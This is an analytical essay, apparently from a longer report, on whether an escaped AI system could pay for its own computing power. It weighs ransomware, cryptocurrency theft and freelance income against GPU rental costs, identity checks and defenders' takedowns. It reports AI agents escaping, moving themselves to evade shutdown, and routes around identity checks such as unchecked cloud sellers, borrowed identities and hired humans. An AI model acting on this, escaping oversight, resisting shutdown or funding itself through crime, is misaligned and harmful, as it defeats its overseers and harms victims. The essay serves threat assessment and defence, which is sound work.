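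Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, tell a story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about an AI system called Sable that acquires its own money and computing power. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals its own model, an eight-terabyte file. It then gets the use of 2,000 GPUs through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from existing server farms. Later it earns more money from scams and from freelance work, using AI-generated video in job interviews.

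Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustrations, not predictions. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. But three of Sable's four options only bring in money, and the story gives little detail about how Sable exchanges that money for GPUs.

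### How much would it have to earn?

Qu and colleagues count a system as self-funding when

**expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts**

over whatever period matters. For a small system this isn't a high bar. They cite one AI model, MiniMax M2.5, whose maker reports an operating cost of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. They also cite a developer who said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At a dollar an hour, that agent would have made a profit of $32, although one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

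A larger model costs more to run. An eight-GPU server that can hold a trillion-parameter model would cost about $175,000 a year at $2.50 per GPU per hour. An intruder selling access to networks at the 2026 average of $439 would need about 400 sales a year, in a market that already has too many sellers. A ransomware operator would need only two victims a year at the 2025 average of just over $100,000 per claimed victim. One month of FaceStealer's takings would pay for the server for more than a century.

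Qu and colleagues point out that a system could also support itself with one narrow line of business or occasional profits. Storing a 500-gigabyte model costs roughly $10 a month at common cloud prices, so a system short of money could shut down most of its servers and wait, as long as a cheap program kept running to restart it.

### What each step requires

Sorting the steps by what a person would have to supply shows where a system on its own would run into trouble.

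| Step | Legal identity | Physical presence | Another person's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn money | Not for stealing cryptocurrency; usually for bank fraud and freelance work | Rarely | Not for theft; a ransom victim has to believe the attacker |
| Hold the money | Not for cryptocurrency in the system's own wallet | No | No |
| Obtain computing power | Often, though some sellers don't check | Not for rented servers; yes for purchased ones | The seller has to accept the customer |
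| Keep running | Whenever a hosting company asks | Not for rented servers | The host has to go on serving the customer |

The evidence that AI systems can earn money through intrusion is mixed. AI agents can break into networks, but JADEPUFFER, for example, destroyed the only thing its victim might have paid for. In Anthropic's search of new smart contracts, the simulated surplus was $218, enough to rent an eight-GPU server for about 11 hours. Nobody has yet documented an AI system stealing money and spending it on its own upkeep.

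Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. That figure is surely too low now. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that leading models in early 2026 could finish well-defined programming tasks that take an expert more than four hours, and that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling about every seven months.

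Holding the money is the easiest step. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that a cryptocurrency network doesn't require the holder of a private key to be a person. AI agents already have wallets. Admirers of a chatbot called Terminal of Truths gave it a token whose value rose above $1 million after the chatbot promoted it.

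But agents can also lose money. Marino and Juels describe one, Lobstar Wilde, that tried to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. No bank can reverse these transfers, and other thieves would have good reason to attack an AI system that kept its savings in cryptocurrency.

For the last step, Qu and colleagues give a simple condition. A system that copies itself to new servers survives if

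**rate of starting new copies > rate at which others shut copies down**

Suppose an AI system has 100 servers, adds ten a week and loses eight. At that rate it grows by 2% a week and doubles in about 35 weeks. If it loses 12 a week instead, it shrinks by 2% a week and halves in about the same time. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy to make the system die out, but they do have to keep removing copies faster than it replaces them.

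There is a little evidence that agents can relocate when defenders try to shut them down. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece by a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, describes an attack by escaped test agents in which the infrastructure "migrated itself to stay ahead of takedown efforts". The details match the Hugging Face attack. Those agents didn't have to pay for anything, though, so the episode shows less about whether they could have covered their own costs.

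### Renting computers and passing identity checks

Obtaining computing power looks like the hardest step, because the seller is usually a company with a legal department. Qu and colleagues call it the choke point because a system with plenty of money can still depend on an account that somebody else can close. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, includes results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the Internet. These skills include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

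On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves to the new machines and keeping access to them.

The tests were simplified versions of the real tasks, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, so renting a computer may not be as easy as the results suggest. A broad category such as "obtaining compute" can also hide one difficult step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, cites tests in which models could start servers at cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves, but struggled particularly with identity verification. The rejected deepfakes that Amazon recorded in late 2026 also suggest that identity checks are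 hard to pass.

How useful a 60% success rate is also depends on whether the system can try again. A system that must complete four steps in a row, each with a 60% chance of success, will succeed only 13% of the time. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance rises to 77%. Extra attempts are likely to help least with identity checks. A failed program is easy to run again, but a company may respond to a failed identity check by blocking the applicant or warning others.

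The results are from models that are now well out of date. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that AI models could break into other machines and copy themselves there, and that two of these models were small enough to run on a high-end home graphics card. A system that spreads this way avoids identity checks, but it has to run on stolen hardware, which the owners can take back. The most capable models may also need specialised equipment. *Signals in the Noise*, published a month later, still concluded that agents couldn't replicate entirely on their own with publicly available techniques. It relied on the AI Security Institute's 2025 work, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to.

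Cloud companies vary in how strictly they check customers' identities. The largest generally ask for a bank-issued payment card and limit how many GPUs a new customer can rent. Smaller ones may ask for much less. In an online discussion of self-replicating AI that began in 2024, one participant said they had rented three servers, each with eight H100 GPUs (the standard AI chip at the time), without any identity check. Qu and colleagues list a service that sells access to many AI models for cryptocurrency, and say that some cloud companies have also begun to accept cryptocurrency.

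In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would not cover cloud companies in other countries, and customers could evade it by using someone else's identity. North Korea's remote workers have found people willing to rent out a real American identity for a small share of the proceeds.

### Advantages over human criminals

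An AI system's main expense is computing power, which a few sellers already offer for cryptocurrency. A system that paid them in stolen bitcoin could skip most of cash-out, so the limit on how fast launderers can work would matter much less. However, a seller who checks where the coins came from might refuse them or, like a broker, charge extra for the risk.

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes harm by AI agents unusually hard to stop, partly because its addresses don't reveal who is behind them. They accept that exchanges and stablecoin issuers can intervene, but think an agent could learn to avoid them. The Binance theft gives some support to both of these claims, since most of the money that companies froze was in stablecoins.

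An AI system also can't go to prison, so it risks only seizure and shutdown. This is a large advantage over a thief in Ohio, but a small one over a thief in Russia, who is unlikely to be arrested.

The police may still find someone to hold responsible. The TechRadar piece argues that an organisation that builds an autonomous agent and fails to contain it is accountable for what the agent does. This accountability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't stop an agent that is already loose. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could also be used to freeze or seize the agent's money.

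Labour could also cost an AI system less than it cost Conti. An eight-GPU server at $2.50 per GPU-hour costs about $14,600 a month, which is what Conti paid eight staff on average. If the server can run 100 agents at once, a figure chosen only for illustration, each agent costs $146 a month, about a twelfth of Conti's average wage. The agents also don't quit or get bored with checking antivirus updates. *Signals in the Noise* adds that an AI system becomes more capable as it gets more computing power, so early gains could help to bring in later ones.

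When a job requires physical presence or a legal identity, the system can hire someone. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where AI agents can already pay people to do tasks in the physical world. The difficulty is trust, as it is for criminal employers generally. Marino and Juels think smart contracts could help. An agent could lock up the payment in advance, and the contract would release it automatically once the work was done, so the worker wouldn't have to trust an anonymous employer.

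Automatic payment by smart contract works well if a program can check the result, for example whether a file matches its description. A smart contract can't verify on its own that somebody kept a laptop switched on or walked into an office, so the agent has to trust a person or device to report it. Automatic payment also wouldn't make recruits more reliable than the Silent Ransom group's were, and police can arrest the recruits even if they can't arrest the employer.

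In 2024 METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, analysed how far rogue agents might spread in this way and found no decisive barrier to their reaching a very large scale. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher who started the online discussion that year, thought the question was whether an AI system could continuously earn enough to rent a GPU, which he put at a dollar an hour. If it could, each copy could pay for another, and the number of copies would grow exponentially until something stopped it. He expected the growth to level off eventually, but feared that by then nobody would be able to get rid of the copies.

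### How many GPUs would the money rent?

The number of GPUs that a sum of money can rent for a year is

**GPUs = money ÷ (hourly price × 8,760)**

because a year has 8,760 hours. H100s rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. Newer chips do more work but cost more, so the last column uses $5.

| Source of money | Amount | GPUs at $2 | GPUs at $3 | GPUs at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the access brokers Chainalysis traced, 2025 | $14 million | 800 | 530 | 320 |
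| A group with 5% of ransomware revenue | $41 million | 2,300 | 1,600 | 940 |
| All ransomware, 2025 | $820 million | 47,000 | 31,000 | 19,000 |
| Binance money that nobody has frozen | $3.5 billion | 200,000 | 133,000 | 80,000 |

Sable's 2,000 GPUs would cost about $44 million a year at $2.50 an hour each, close to the revenue of a single ransomware group with a 5% share, so the story's assumption about money is quite modest. But the GPUs could hold no more than 20 copies of an eight-terabyte model, because each copy would fill at least 100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

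These figures are all upper limits because they assume that the AI system keeps the whole sum, with nothing going to affiliates, launderers or failed attempts, and spends all of it on GPUs. The Binance money also came from a single theft and would rent 133,000 GPUs for only one year. To keep renting them, the system would need to steal the same amount again.

Legitimate AI companies have far more computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, the $2 and $3 columns work out as follows.

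| Source of money | Power used by the GPUs | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A group with 5% of ransomware revenue | 2–3 megawatts | 0.2–0.3% |
| All ransomware, 2025 | 44–66 megawatts | 5–7% |
| Binance money that nobody has frozen | 186–280 megawatts | 20–30% |

Even these shares overstate the thieves' computing power, since Colossus 2 mostly has newer chips that do more computing per watt. An AI system that captured every ransom in the world could rent the equivalent of less than a fifteenth of one company's data centre. That is a lot of computing power for a criminal, and more than enough to run thousands of agents, but it isn't enough to compete with the leading AI companies at building better models.

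### Paying for it without being noticed

In the online discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that it would be hard to stop AI systems from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. He also thought that a system big enough to spend serious money would have to fool the police, and that running more agents would make it easier to detect. However, he thought superintelligent systems could overcome these obstacles.

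Another participant disagreed about how easy the purchases would be to stop. GPUs are spread around the world, many sellers ask few questions, and a rogue system could work through intermediaries or as many separate cells. The participant thought it might be difficult to shut such systems down completely, even with a concerted government effort, but that governments could keep them from getting most of the world's GPUs and that getting GPUs would become harder for them over time. Qu and colleagues take a similar position, writing that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence".

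So the disagreement is mostly about size. Suppose that a seller who doesn't check identities will let each customer have 24 GPUs, the number that the participant rented. Then

- one eight-GPU server takes one account;
- Sable's 2,000 GPUs take 84;
- the GPUs that all ransomware revenue could rent take 1,300 to 2,000;
- the GPUs that the unfrozen Binance money could rent take 5,500 to 8,300.

These accounts are the equivalent of a bank thief's money mules. One is easy to find, but thousands of them, each paying well over $1,000 a day in cryptocurrency, would make up a large part of the business of the small companies that accept such customers, and somebody would probably wonder who the customers were. A single accommodating supplier could replace many small ones, though, just as the hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank needed only one bank branch.

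Buying the hardware outright wouldn't avoid attention either. The system would need people to receive the machines and plug them in, and 2,000 GPUs use about as much electricity as 2,000 American homes.

*Signals in the Noise* predicts that an AI system's early attempts to gather resources may leave obvious traces, and that a more capable system may learn to hide its traces and slow down to avoid notice. But a system that slows down must still pay rent for its computing power, whether or not it is earning, and the delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, change passwords and freeze cryptocurrency.

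### Competing with people who have the same AI

The total available to thieves also limits growth. If a line of crime brings in a fixed amount each year, then

**servers it can support = total takings ÷ yearly cost of a server**

If an AI system replaced every human access broker, the $14 million that Chainalysis traced to them would pay for 80 eight-GPU servers at $175,000 each. All ransomware payments together would cover about 4,700. More copies of the system would find more victims, but they would also compete with one another, and over a hundred ransomware groups already pursue organisations that mostly refuse to pay. Competition for this limited income would probably constrain Segerie's exponential growth long before a shortage of servers to rent did.

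Defenders can use AI as well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change the world around it. They argue that society can limit that power without having to make the AI itself safe. For example, to stop deceptive emails, they would rely more on email filters and browsers than on teaching models not to write them. They also expect automated bug-finding to help defenders more than attackers, because a company can search its own software before releasing it.

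Their first point holds up well here, because freezes, identity checks and backups work however clever the intruder is. The second is less certain, because many companies are slow to install fixes and a small AI system needs only a few such victims.

An AI system working alone also has to compete with criminals who use AI. They can run the same models on the same servers, and they have passports, bank accounts and people who know them. If a host closes an agent's account, the criminal can supply a name to open a new one. Qu and colleagues expect developers of self-funding agents to want to share the agents' wallet at first, so that they can take some of the profit. The developer can then cut off the money, and police have someone to arrest, but the agent gets help with the steps it finds hardest. A system that gave up such a partner would keep all its takings but have to find that help elsewhere.
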